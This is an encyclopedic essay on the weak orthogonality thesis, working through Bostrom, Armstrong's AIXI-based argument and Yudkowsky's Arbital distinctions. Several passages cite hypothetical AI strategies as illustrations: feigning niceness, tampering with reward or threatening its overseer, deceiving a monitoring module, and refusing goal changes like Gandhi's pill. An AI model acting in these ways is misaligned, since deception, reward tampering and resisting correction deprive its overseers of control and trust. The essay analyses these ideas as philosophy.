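# The weak orthogonality thesis: whether an agent of any intelligence could have any goal

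## What the thesis claims: Bostrom's formulation of 2012

The weak orthogonality thesis is the claim that arbitrarily intelligent agents with more or less any final goal can exist. It comes out of a debate about whether a machine much more intelligent than any human would also have to be decent. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) named the broader claim behind it the orthogonality thesis and gave that claim its standard wording.

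Many people expect a highly intelligent agent to have good goals. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014), a blog commentary, traces this expectation to how people think about clever humans, who they hope will also be wise and benevolent. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True*, an essay opposing the thesis, argues that a machine ten million times smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann would work out that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not, and would act accordingly. The essay quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that accepting a practical version of the thesis means giving up on education and knowledge as "instruments for moral betterment".

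Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, to mean skill at prediction, planning and means-ends reasoning, whatever the ends. A philosopher might call someone irrational for wanting above all to count every blade of grass in the world. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* points out that an economist would ask only whether that person's preferences are consistent and whether he acts on them. Bostrom's view is closer to the economist's, but he also requires the agent to be good at getting what it wants.

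An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve a final goal. The stock example is the paperclip maximizer, an agent whose only final goal is that there be as many paperclips as possible. Its instrumental goals would include getting steel, factories and a good grasp of physics. They might also include being liked. In Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky lists "Pretend to be nice (for now)" among the strategies open to it. In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) imagine a victim pleading with the machine for his life. If it were killing him because of an arithmetic mistake, he could save himself by pointing out the mistake. Otherwise he would have to show that sparing him would lead to more paperclips.

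### The wording and what it leaves open

Bostrom writes that "intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely ...". By this he means that "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle go with "more or less any final goal". Orthogonal means at right angles, as on a graph with intelligence along one axis and final goals along the other. Each point on the graph is a possible agent, and moving along one axis doesn't require moving along the other.

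For high levels of intelligence, the claim with its quantifiers written out is this:

For more or less every final goal and every level of intelligence, there is a possible agent with that goal and at least that much intelligence.

The thesis allows a different agent for each pair of goal and level of intelligence (treating intelligence as a single number is a simplification), so it doesn't require one design that accepts every goal. Yudkowsky says on Arbital that the thesis covers the whole space of possible designs, and that a particular design may accept only certain goals, such as goals about its own sensor readings. A machine that began by wanting paperclips and became kind as it became more intelligent would therefore not refute the thesis, because some other machine might not become kind. To refute it, one would have to show that above some level of intelligence, no possible agent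 could have any of the goals in some large class.

Bostrom limits the claim further in a footnote. The thesis implies that nearly any combination of goal and intelligence is "logically possible", but not that it would be practically easy to give a superintelligent agent some arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans, even for engineers who already knew how to build the intelligence. The thesis therefore does not address what anyone could build, whether agents with different goals would be equally efficient, or which agents are likely to appear. Bostrom also believes that simple goals, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to build in than human-like values, but the thesis does not depend on this.

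People often confuse the question of whether such an agent is possible with the question of whether it is likely. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), for example, dismisses paperclip scenarios as "highly unrealistic" because intelligence and values evolved together, so that what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If that is correct, it makes a paperclip maximizer improbable but not impossible.

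The word "weak" was added after Bostrom's formulation, to distinguish the claim that an agent of any intelligence with any goal could exist from a strong thesis, which says that such an agent involves no difficulty beyond working out how to achieve the goal. In 2013, Armstrong defended a narrower version in *General Purpose Intelligence* and argued that such agents are physically as well as logically possible.

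### Exceptions

Bostrom admits some constraints, which he calls weak. A very unintelligent system may be unable to hold very complex motivations, because these take up memory. An agent has a goal only if the goal steers its decisions, and this may require processing power and perhaps some intelligence. A mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

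Cannon (2012), in *How strong are constraints on intelligent purpose?*, replied that at least two of them, the one on complex motivations and the one on minds that modify themselves, look strong. He is right that, for any given agent, innumerable purposes are too complex for it to hold and innumerable others would undermine whoever pursued them. But complexity and the need to steer decisions can only set a minimum level of intelligence for a goal, which is compatible with the claim as written out above. If some goal needs a mind of level 50, that mind also serves as the required example for level 10 and every other level up to 50, and above that the constraint rules nothing out.

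The wish to be stupid is a more serious exception because it applies to highly intelligent agents. An agent with this goal could exist for a while, but it could not last. Cannon's self-undermining purposes are of the same kind. Whether a short-lived agent is enough to support the thesis depends on how the thesis is used. Anyone worried about how a superintelligence will behave over years needs the thesis to cover agents that keep both their goals and their intelligence. Miller and colleagues take Bostrom's repeated "more or less" to describe what is typically possible, not an exceptionless law. This seems right, but Bostrom doesn't say how many goals could be ruled out before "more or less any" became false.

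### Hume on belief and desire

If intelligence leads to morality, it presumably does so through beliefs. A clever agent acquires true beliefs, including some about right and wrong, and those beliefs move it to act. David Hume thought the last step impossible, because beliefs cannot motivate action without a desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Motivation* (2006) gives the example of someone who judges that an antibiotic is the most effective cure for an infection but has no motivation to take it. On the Humean theory of motivation, a moral belief also fails to motivate unless the person has a relevant desire. The entry describes this as probably still the dominant view, but notes that Thomas Nagel, John McDowell, Thomas Scanlon and several others reject it.

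If Hume is right, the route is closed. But Bostrom does not want the thesis to depend on him, and describes three ways in which it could be true even if some beliefs do motivate on their own:

- The agent might have standing desires strong enough to override whatever its beliefs urge.
- High intelligence might not bring those particular beliefs with it.
- It might be possible to build an optimizing system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, and to point that system at any goal.

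These are not equally good. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* says a staunch moral realist (someone who thinks there are objective moral facts) would reply to the point about overriding desires that moral beliefs would override the desires instead. Few would support this reply, since contemporary philosophers, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, apparently all reject the idea that moral motivation ordinarily overrides everything else. *The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* objects instead that developers cannot write desires directly into a modern AI system and have to train it and accept the desires that emerge. This affects what developers can build, but not whether an agent with overriding desires is possible.

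The suggestion about missing beliefs is harder to refute. Bostrom can grant that a superintelligence would hold a vast number of true beliefs. He needs only the claim that skill at getting what one wants does not guarantee true moral beliefs. The suggestion about an alien optimizer is the weakest of the three, if only because it is so unclear what in such an agent would correspond to a belief.

### The man who does not mind Tuesdays

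Some philosophers use "rational" to judge both what a person wants and how well he pursues it. Bostrom chose the word "intelligence" to avoid that usage, and he illustrates the difference with a character from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984).

The man is a hedonist who cares equally about every part of his future, except that he never cares about pain or pleasure on a future Tuesday. Offered a very painful operation next Tuesday or a much milder one on Wednesday, he picks Tuesday. Parfit rules out any mistake that might explain the choice. The man knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he himself will be in pain, and that Tuesday is only a name in a conventional calendar. His indifference is a bare fact about him. Parfit is arguing against followers of Hume, who hold that a desire is open to rational criticism only if it involves a mistaken belief. This man has no mistaken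 belief, and Parfit still says: "Preferring the worse of two pains, for no reason, is irrational."

Sharon Street has defended the man against the charge of irrationality by suggesting that he might feel detached from pain on Tuesdays, as a Buddhist monk might on hot coals, and so not really suffer. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) objects that this changes the example, and proposes a cleaner test in which the man must choose between intense suffering on Tuesday, in a machine that makes him believe it is Wednesday, and moderate suffering on Wednesday itself. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to Tuesdays as such, and if he chooses Tuesday, he looks as irrational as Parfit thought.

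Bostrom doesn't need to settle this dispute. He needs only the claim that the man is not necessarily unintelligent, which is hard to deny. The man does face an unusual planning problem, because when Tuesday arrives he will mind the pain and try to escape the operation. A good planner would foresee this on Monday and pay a nonrefundable deposit. He would be a terrible planner if he were trying to minimize his lifetime pain, but he does not have that aim.

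*The Orthogonality Thesis is Not Obviously True* draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that a fully rational man would drop his indifference to Tuesdays, so a sufficiently intelligent machine would give up its goal of making paperclips. This inference requires that great intelligence bring with it rationality in Parfit's fuller sense. In support, the essay argues that a machine would need to master mathematics to take over the world, and that mathematical facts are no more visible in nature than moral ones, so general reasoning that can discover the first should also discover the second. This is a fair reason to expect a superintelligence to have moral knowledge, but it leaves open whether that knowledge would motivate it. The essay itself puts the probability of the orthogonality thesis near 50 percent.

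### Moral truths that motivate

The main philosophical objection is that moral truths motivate whoever grasps them, so an agent intelligent enough to grasp them could not go on caring only about paperclips. J. L. Mackie attributed a similar view to Plato, whose philosopher-kings can hold unchecked power because knowing the Good ensures that they pursue it.

Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, separates three assumptions in the objection: an objectively true morality exists (moral realism), any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn what it is (which he labels moral cognitivism), and any such agent that has learned it will act on it (moral internalism). He is sceptical of this combination, which he calls the Moral Realism Tall Order. However, Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey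 in which about 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned towards moral realism and about 41 percent towards internalism. Fewer will hold both views than those figures might suggest, because realists are more likely than others to think that a person can judge an act right and not be motivated to do it.

The objection's reach also depends on how strongly the moral truths motivate. If grasping them produces only some motivation, which other desires can outweigh, the objection rules out a superintelligence that cares about nothing except paperclips, but not one that is faintly reluctant to turn the planet into paperclips and still does it. To show that a superintelligence would be moral, the objector needs the overriding kind of motivation that Mackie found in Plato.

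Bostrom replies that even if there are moral facts that motivate anyone who fully comprehends them, an agent could have flawless instrumental rationality while lacking some other faculty that full rationality requires, or the faculty needed to comprehend those facts. Dung reaches a similar conclusion by considering the amoralist, a person who can write excellent ethics papers but does not care at all about acting well. A strict internalist accepts that such people exist but denies that they make genuine moral judgements. Dung remarks that it "is not comforting" to conclude, by the same reasoning, that a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips has not made a genuine moral judgement.

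One objection is that a machine built to make paperclips might reflect on its goal and reject it. Häggström answers that it would need a standard for comparing goals, and the standard it has is the number of paperclips. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors pressed him on why the machine could not reject that standard too, Häggström replied that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. Its goal would have been to make paperclips until it found something worthier to do. He later conceded that this reply is a little circular, because it assumes that stable final goals like making paperclips are possible, which the objection, if sound, disproves.

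Bostrom's reply works only if an agent can plan well without understanding morality, and perhaps for many goals it cannot. To carry out any plan that affects people, an agent must predict how they will react, and people react partly on moral grounds. If predicting them well requires understanding the moral truths behind their conduct, and understanding those truths motivates an agent to act on them, then an agent able to outwit humanity would lose the wish to harm it. The region of Bostrom's graph where high intelligence meets hostile goals would then be empty, except for agents whose plans were too small or too remote for anyone to notice and agents so powerful that nobody's reaction mattered. In that case, his claim that intelligence can be combined with "more or less any final goal" would be an exaggeration.

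The step from prediction to comprehension is doubtful. To predict what people will do, an agent needs to know what they believe about right and wrong, whether or not they are correct. An atheist, for example, can predict when a monk will pray. If this knowledge falls short of real moral understanding, as the objector may answer, then prediction does not require such understanding, and a hostile planner can do without it.

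Yudkowsky gives the name "universalist moral internalism" to the view that what is right must motivate every being that understands it. On Arbital he sets out what someone who holds it can say about the paperclip maximizer:

- The reasoning about the machine contains a hidden flaw.
- The machine is not truly intelligent, even if it can enclose a star to capture its energy.
- It does not truly understand what is right, even if it predicts everything humans will say and think on the subject.
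- It falls short of being an intact mind, in some way that makes it less capable.
- Nihilism is correct, since a true moral argument would have to persuade everyone and none persuades this machine.
- The view is false as a description of how agents behave.

Refusing to call an agent that wants paperclips "intelligent", or to say that it "understands", doesn't change what it can do, and Bostrom already allows that it may lack moral understanding. Someone who claims that the agent would be less capable does disagree with him, because that claim implies the agent would fail at some task of prediction or planning. But a modest handicap would count only against the strong thesis. To refute the weak thesis, the handicap would have to limit how intelligent such an agent could become.

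## Armstrong's argument of 2013 that such agents can exist

Bostrom argued mainly that the orthogonality thesis is compatible with several theories of motivation. Stuart Armstrong, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, wanted to show directly that the agents it describes can exist. He set moral realism aside because nobody can currently settle it by evidence, and asked which goals an algorithm could have. Like Bostrom, he used "intelligence" to mean efficiency at achieving goals. He identified an agent's goals by what it does, so if an agent ends up making ice cream wherever it starts, ice cream is one of its goals.

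The argument has three steps, covering first ideal agents with unlimited computing power, then agents that could physically exist, and finally agents that people could build. At most the first two steps are needed to support the weak thesis, because it is not about what anyone could build.

### The restricted thesis

Armstrong concedes that Bostrom's claim, "taken literally, is false". He defends a narrower one: "High-intelligence agents can exist having more or less any final goals", provided that the goals are not too complex to use and do not refer to the agent's own intelligence. The first condition excludes goals that take five planets' worth of material to describe or the agent twenty years to check. The second excludes the wish to be less efficient, which Bostrom had also treated as an exception, and the wish to impress people who want the agent to be less efficient.

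His oddest example is an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of the more intelligent being it could become. Any consistent formal system that can do arithmetic has a Gödel statement, which is true but which the system cannot prove. So if the agent became the more intelligent being, it could not prove the statement. But this shows only that the agent would fail, and Armstrong says in a footnote that an agent can have an impossible goal, such as disproving a basic rule of logic. The wish to be less efficient is a better reason for the exclusion.

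A reader of the 2012 draft that Armstrong put online for comment saw a problem with the phrase "more or less any" as applied to goals. If a goal is a ranking of all possible states of the world, and there are infinitely many states, then there are more goals than finite descriptions, so almost every goal is too complex for any agent. The reader proposed a different claim, that if an agent with some goal is possible, so is a much more intelligent agent with the same goal. This claim doesn't depend on counting goals, and it still implies that bad goals need not disappear above some level of intelligence.

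Armstrong also states a second thesis, that high intelligence places "extremely little constraint on what final goals an agent could have". He calls it weaker, and in one respect it is, because it allows that there may be some goals no intelligent agent could have. But he applies it to agents that people could build, so it goes beyond the claim that such agents can exist. The draft said that people able to build a human-level AI could give it more or less any final goal. The published wording is more cautious, though critics later objected that it moves from a claim about what is possible to one about what is likely.

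### An ideal agent

For the first step Armstrong relies on AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an agent with unlimited computing power that maximizes expected reward. AIXI acts in cycles. In cycle $k$ it takes an action $a_k$, then receives an observation $o_k$ and a reward $r_k$, which is a number. Its life ends after cycle $m$. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its decision rule in one line:

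$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}\,[r_k+\cdots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1..a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1..o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

It is easiest to read from the right:

- $q$ is a computer program that might be a correct description of the environment, and $U$ is a universal machine, a computer that can run any program. The last sum includes only programs that, given the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$, produce exactly the observations and rewards in question. Programs that contradict what AIXI has already seen drop out.
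- $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits. A program of 10 bits gets a weight of 1/1,024 and one of 20 bits about a millionth, so simple explanations count for most.
- $[r_k+\cdots+r_m]$ is the total reward from now until the end.
- Each remaining $\sum$ averages over what the environment might do next, and each $\max$ picks the best action in reply. They alternate because later choices can depend on what AIXI has seen by then. The $\arg\max$ at the front picks out the best action to take now.

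The goal appears only in the square bracket. The sum to its right is used for forecasting, and the alternating sums and maxima to its left are used for planning. Nothing AIXI learns can change the bracket, because everything it learns goes into the forecasts. A moral realist may reply that AIXI therefore never really understands morality, but Bostrom already allows for that.

A smaller planner also shows that changing an agent's goal can change its choice without changing its forecasts. Suppose it forecasts that plan A will yield 100 paperclips and no meals, and that plan B will yield 10 paperclips and 50 meals. If it wants only paperclips, it chooses A, and if it wants only meals, it chooses B. If it wants both, and counts a meal as worth $v$ paperclips, A is worth 100 and B is worth 10 + 50$v$, so it chooses B once $v$ exceeds 1.8.

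*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* objects that classical decision theory assumes knowledge and goals are separate, because it represents them with independent variables. This is a fair description of the planner, which illustrates the separation but doesn't prove that real minds have it. Even AIXI's forecasts are independent of its goal only for a given history. As Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) explain in *From AGI to ASI*, AIXI explores when it expects the resulting knowledge to bring more reward. Two such agents with different goals would therefore explore differently and learn different things. But the weak thesis requires only that some possible agents keep knowledge and goals separate, so it can be true even if evolved minds do not.

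### The limits of AIXI

In the draft, Armstrong wrote that AIXI works with any utility function, a rule that scores each outcome by how much the agent wants it. A reader replied that AIXI can maximize only the reward it receives through its senses. Armstrong accepted the correction and wrote in the published paper that any measurable goal can be paired with a reward signal, so that the agent is rewarded for achieving the goal.

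This repair weakens the argument more than Armstrong acknowledges. An AIXI that receives reward for each paperclip has reward as its final goal and paperclips as an instrumental goal. If it could get more reward by tampering with the paperclip counter, it would. Hutter says AIXI might manipulate or threaten the teacher who hands out the reward. Strictly speaking, then, standard AIXI shows only that great intelligence is compatible with one final goal, reward.

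Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, close much of this gap. They replace the sum of rewards with a utility function of the agent's whole history of actions and inputs. They prove that a best policy (a rule for choosing actions) exists whenever this function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make very little difference to the utility. Without continuity there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent is rewarded only the first time it takes a certain action, and the reward at step $t$ is 1 − 1/$t$. Waiting one more step always increases the reward, but an agent that waits forever gets nothing. This hardly counts against the weak thesis, because an agent that acts at step 1,000 gets 0.999 and no agent can reach 1.

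Even the extended AIXI has goals only about its own actions and inputs. Its goal could be to receive camera images of paperclips, but a goal about actual paperclips is harder, because the agent would have to identify paperclips in every hypothesis it considers. These hypotheses are arbitrary programs with no common ontology, or set of things and categories used to describe the world. One program might simulate atoms and another might use categories that no human would recognize. Armstrong suggests a different ideal agent that avoids part of this problem. In his design, a supercomputer outside the universe understands physics, calculates the future and advises an obedient agent inside. Physics provides a fixed ontology, so the agent can pursue paperclips if someone can define a paperclip in physical terms.

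Armstrong also overstates how good AIXI is. He says it is more successful than any other agent "up to a finite constant". According to Genewein and colleagues, AIXI earns the highest expected reward on average over all computable environments, but other agents can do better in particular ones. The average depends on AIXI's prior, which is the set of weights it gives to programs before it has seen anything, and the prior depends on the choice of the machine $U$. For pure prediction, changing the machine adds only a limited number of errors, but Leike and Hutter (2015) proved in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* that AIXI has no comparable guarantee.

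Their proof uses a prior they call dogmatic. For any chosen computable policy, however foolish, this prior gives most of its weight to an environment that behaves normally while the agent follows the policy but gives zero reward forever once it deviates. AIXI will then follow the policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. Since it never deviates, it never discovers that deviating would not end its rewards. In one of their examples, the policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, so AIXI gets a third of the bits right when random guessing would get half.

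These agents fail because of what they believe, so a dogmatic AIXI that wanted meals would do as badly as one that wanted paperclips. Leike and Hutter consider such priors unnatural. Making the agent explore more can help, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) also notes, though exploration can be dangerous. The weak thesis needs only one adequate prior for each goal, but Armstrong cannot establish it just by citing AIXI as the best possible agent.

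The most obvious limit is that no computer can run AIXI. A program could keep improving its approximation of what AIXI would do, but there is no general way to determine when the approximation is correct. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, constructed a computable version, AIXItl, that outperforms every other agent with computing time $t$ and program length $l$. AIXItl's own computing time is on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$. For programs of 1,000 bits, about as much information as 125 characters of text, $2^l$ is roughly 10<sup>301</sup>. AIXItl, like AIXI, is therefore not an example of an agent that could physically exist.

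### From ideal agents to physical ones

To get from unlimited agents to limited ones, Armstrong imagines an agent like AIXI that has some goal G and the task of designing an AI that could exist in our world and would pursue G. With its vast intelligence it would design the limited agent that is most effective at achieving G. The designer is impossible, but its design is not, so a highly intelligent agent with goal G can exist. Anyone who denies this, Armstrong says, must believe that for some goal G:

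1. No efficient real-world algorithm with goal G can exist.
2. A designer with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail to make one.
3. A highly motivated human society would also fail, even with a million years and huge resources.
4. A rich human society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so (here the society itself counts as the algorithm).
5. The same is true of any alien society.
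6. No pattern of reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, could produce such an algorithm.
7. No evolutionary or environmental pressures could produce one.

The list is less forceful than it looks because, as Armstrong says, the other six claims follow from the first. One reader of his draft pointed out that anyone who thinks G is incompatible with intelligence will accept all seven at once. Another thought it fairly modest to claim that some goal meets these conditions. That is true of a single goal, but refuting the thesis requires a large class of them.

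Armstrong thinks the fourth claim contradicts everything we know about human nature. A rich society determined to make paperclips could surely make a great many. But if it did so for money or under threat, paperclips would be only an instrumental goal. The example is therefore good evidence that people can pursue almost any goal competently, and weaker evidence that an intelligent agent could have almost any final goal.

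Armstrong's designer argument comes close to assuming its conclusion, because it needs the further premise that, for most goals, the most effective limited agent is a highly intelligent one that keeps the goal. There are only finitely many designs up to a given size, so some design must be at least as good for G as any other, but that design might not be intelligent. If G is that a certain stone should stay where it is, the best design might be little more than a clamp. More seriously, suppose that any limited mind able to plan at a high level would come to understand morality and abandon G. The designer would foresee this and build many simple machines instead, doing its best for G without producing an intelligent agent that had G as its goal.

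A denier who accepts the first step, that an unlimited agent can combine G with great intelligence, has to explain why limited computing power would make the two incompatible. One possible explanation is that limited agents need shortcuts, and that in animals these depend on values. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* describes pain as a signal of possible harm and bitter taste as a signal of possible poison. By the same reasoning, a paperclip maker would need shortcuts suited to paperclips, such as an aversion to rust. This may make it hard to give a finished mind a new goal, but it is no reason to think that a mind designed for that goal from the start is impossible.

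### Agents that people could build

The third step concerns what people could build. Armstrong says his arguments here make his thesis more likely but do not prove it. He starts with AI of human-level intelligence. He argues that people who could build such an AI could give it any goal that a human has ever had, most directly by digitally copying that person's mind. His examples of human variety include saints, firefighters, serial killers and self-cannibals. A reader of the draft objected that some serial killers hate their compulsion, which makes it doubtful that killing is their final goal. Armstrong replied that he needed only some cases to exist.

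Human goals are still a small part of the range Armstrong wants to cover. He suggests extending them by training, for example by rewarding a saintly AI for ever more saintly behaviour. More speculatively, he imagines editing the mind of a charity worker who is obsessed with saving distant people he never meets, and replacing the goal of saving lives with that of maximizing the number of paperclips.

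People's instrumental goals are more varied than their final ones. They fill in forms, walk dogs and put sharks into tanks, and under threat of death they will do almost anything, without becoming any less intelligent. Armstrong proposes building such a threat into an AI. A simple module measures progress towards G and threatens to erase the rest of the system, which is as intelligent as a human and wants to survive. However, the intelligent part has a motive to deceive the simple part, just as AIXI has a motive to tamper with the source of its reward, and it becomes better at deception as its intelligence grows. Armstrong notes that a humanlike module might come to share G, as hostages sometimes take their captor's side, which would make the threat unnecessary.

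Two agents with different goals could also form a single AI, with a procedure for negotiating a joint goal. Armstrong thinks that this pair need not be less intelligent than its members. He concludes that people could "nearly certainly" use such methods to give a human-level AI any goal that humans can comprehend, which is a strong claim to base on thought experiments.

### Convergence, Incompleteness and the oracle

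Armstrong considers his thesis most vulnerable for superintelligence. People would have to reach superintelligence by some process, such as an AI repeatedly improving itself, and that process might be unable to produce agents with certain goals. He distinguishes two ways the thesis could fail. The first, incompleteness, is that there are large categories of goals that no superintelligence designed by humans could have. The second, convergence, is that all superintelligences designed by humans would have one of a small set of goals, smaller than the range of current human motivations. Both are compatible with the weak thesis, because there may be possible agents that humans could never design.

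Armstrong argues against Convergence that a builder with goal G will want its creation to share G, and will take precautions if it suspects that the goal might change. For Convergence to be true, such builders must fail for the vast majority of goals, even if they know about the danger, and even if the builder is an AI improving itself. He also asks why failed attempts should all end in the same few goals when accidents and bugs could produce many different ones. He admits that the argument is weaker against Incompleteness, since it is more plausible that some types of goal are unreachable.

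A reader of the draft suggested how Convergence might happen despite a builder's precautions. Perhaps an AI needs "philosophical ability" to improve itself beyond a certain point, and perhaps this ability reliably leads it to decide that one particular goal is right. Then a builder could not withhold the ability without stopping the improvement. Armstrong replied that he was trying to show that this was very unlikely, not impossible. But his argument about builders doesn't show that it is very unlikely, because it assumes that a careful builder can prevent the AI's goal from changing. The suggestion is only a conjecture, but it would threaten the weak thesis too if every highly intelligent agent needed this ability.

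Armstrong gives some arguments that people could get a superintelligence to serve almost any goal by overseeing or constraining it. He also argues from oracles, which are superintelligent AIs that accurately answer questions about the world, including what would happen if someone took a certain action. He imagines connecting an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The human-level AI asks the oracle about the results of its possible actions, then takes the action that best achieves G. Armstrong says the combined system is a superintelligent AI with goal G, so anyone who thinks such an AI is impossible must also think oracles are impossible.

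The combined system Armstrong describes may not be superintelligent. A human-level AI will think of only human-level plans, and it cannot ask the oracle about every alternative, because a plan with 50 yes-or-no decisions has more than 10<sup>15</sup> versions. The AI would do better to ask which action would lead to the most paperclips, but then the oracle has to do the planning as well as the forecasting. Armstrong has a good reply, which is that every superintelligence must be able to search for plans and predict their results to pursue its own goal. Anyone who denies the thesis has to explain why this skill would work for some goals but not for others.

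Armstrong presents this as an argument about what people could build, but it supports the weak thesis better than the designer argument does. It assumes only that an oracle and a modest agent with goal G could exist and be connected, not that a single highly intelligent mind could have G. The remaining objection is that there could not be an oracle that helps with any goal, perhaps because a mind that understood the world so well would care how others used its answers and refuse to help with some plans.

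## How weak and strong forms were told apart, 2015 to 2021

Even if an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake is possible, it could be worse at making them than someone who makes them for money. Armstrong's arguments don't rule this out, because he asked mainly whether such agents can exist. On Arbital, Yudkowsky separates existence from competence. The weak form is that, since making paperclips is a tractable goal, at least one possible mind design would pursue it. The strong form adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or unusually complicated, because "the agent is as tractable as the goal". Yudkowsky also mentions an "ultraweak" form without defining it. He seems to mean that some mind has the goal, even if that mind is feeble or defective.

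The Arbital article changed while people were arguing about it. Christiano (2015), an AI researcher, posted his first comment on 28 December 2015, and Geraschenko (2016), another reader, posted his on 15 January 2016, so both were answering an earlier version. The weak and strong wordings were in the article by July 2017, according to its revision history. In November 2023 Yudkowsky changed one statement of the strong form. The wording had been that there was no extra difficulty in "creating" such an agent, which sounded like a claim about engineering, and it is now that there is none in the agent's "existence". Jessica Taylor later considered the Arbital wordings as alternatives to Bostrom's in *The Obliqueness Thesis*.

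### Goals that aliens could pay for

A goal is tractable if a capable mind could work out how to achieve it. To test this, Yudkowsky imagines aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip. People would have to estimate how many paperclips a policy would produce and search for one that would produce many. Neither task is especially hard. People would also remember to harvest food, since they couldn't make paperclips if they starved. An agent that wants paperclips for their own sake has the same two tasks, so Yudkowsky sees no reason for it to do worse.

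His example of an intractable goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the universe's quantum state equal zero as often as possible. A hash function turns an input of any length into a string of fixed length, here 512 bits, and a tiny change in the input scrambles the whole output. Nobody could write down the quantum state of the universe, and even with a description of it, no known method beats trial and error, which has about one chance in 10<sup>154</sup> of success per try. Someone paid to pursue this goal would fail, and so would an agent that wanted it. That failure would not count against the strong thesis, because the goal itself is intractable.

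The strong thesis would be true by definition if every difficulty counted as part of the goal. Yudkowsky avoids this by counting only the difficulty of finding outward actions, such as building a factory. The strong thesis would therefore be false if a paperclip maximizer had special trouble making sure it kept wanting paperclips, while an agent that wanted to be nice to everyone had no such trouble. He does exclude goals that dictate how the agent must think, such as making paperclips for some final reason other than valuing paperclips.

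He also describes a case that would refute the strong form, in which a paperclip maximizer could keep its goal only if a blind spot stopped it from noticing how pointless paperclips are. A superintelligence that made paperclips in exchange for galaxies would not need the blind spot, so it could plan better. The weak thesis would still hold if the maximizer could make up for the blind spot with more computing power, for example twice as much.

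Yudkowsky argues that an agent's goals need not handicap it, because useful instrumental goals are available to every agent. If studying electromagnetism leads to more paperclips, a paperclip-making machine as clever as its critics will study it, even without curiosity. A critic who predicts that the machine would neglect electromagnetism and fall behind is claiming to know a better way to make paperclips than the machine does. This argument is convincing for large decisions. For small ones, a curious agent might save the time that the machine uses to calculate whether each piece of research is worthwhile, although the machine could presumably give itself a habit of curiosity for the same reason.

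### What the number of possible minds proves

The oldest argument on Yudkowsky's list is based on the number of possible minds. There are 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> possible designs a million bits long, and each is another chance for some mind to have a given property, which would disprove the claim that no mind has it.

The argument from the number of possible minds would equally support the existence of minds that believe 2 + 2 = 5. Some program surely has that belief, but it may be weak, limited in how intelligent it could become, or harder to specify. Yudkowsky accepts that, for someone who doubts the orthogonality thesis, the argument supports at best the ultraweak form.

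Geraschenko used circular preferences to make a similar objection. An agent with such preferences might prefer apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. If it will pay a penny for each swap it prefers, a trader can repeat the three swaps until it has no money. The argument that there are many possible minds supports the existence of a superintelligence with circular preferences as well as it supports the existence of one that wants paperclips. Geraschenko compared the argument to claiming that some integer must have two distinct prime factorizations "because there are so many integers". A theorem shows that no integer does, and he suspected that other theorems restrict the goals of agents with great cognitive power.

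He also complained that defenders could adjust the range of goals to suit themselves. If "any goal" means any goal that our current understanding of intelligence does not exclude, he thought the thesis was unlikely to be true. If it means any goal that a powerful agent can have, the thesis is a tautology. Yudkowsky replied that the arguments that depend on the thesis still work if it covers only noncircular preferences, since a friendly AI and a paperclip maximizer would both remain possible. That is a fair answer about those two agents, but "more or less any goal" covers far more, and Yudkowsky did not say where the range ends.

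Yudkowsky has a better answer to the comparison with arithmetic. Ranking paperclips above people does not change how quarks behave, so an agent with an unusual ranking can still predict quarks correctly. We have no similar reason to think that a mind with false beliefs about sums could predict as well as others. He also suggests that a paperclip maximizer need consider only factual questions, such as how many paperclips an action would produce. It would not disagree with people about the value of human life, because it would never consider the subject. Its behaviour would therefore not be evidence that one morality is as good as another.

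### Keeping a goal and growing powerful with it

Reflective stability is the tendency of an agent to keep its goals when it modifies itself. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he expects that taking it would lead to murders, which he does not want. A paperclip maximizer would likewise refuse to become an agent that cares about people, because it expects such an agent would make fewer paperclips.

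A critic could try the same argument with a false belief. Someone who thinks the sky is green would refuse to be altered to think it is blue, since he would expect the new belief to be false. Yudkowsky replies that an intelligent agent has a reason to check. It knows that the colour it sees depends on the colour the sky actually is, so it will look up and change its mind. The paperclip maximizer has no similar reason to make its goal depend on what it sees, because it does not expect this to produce more paperclips.

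Geraschenko replied on Arbital that the Gandhi's pill argument shows only that agents will try to preserve their preferences, and "not that they can become arbitrarily powerful while doing so". For example, traders can exploit an agent with circular preferences, and the agent would keep that weakness if it preserved those preferences. This is a good objection, and to reach the weak thesis Yudkowsky needs the further premise that wanting paperclips is not a weakness of this kind. No one has shown that it is one, but the Gandhi's pill argument doesn't rule it out.

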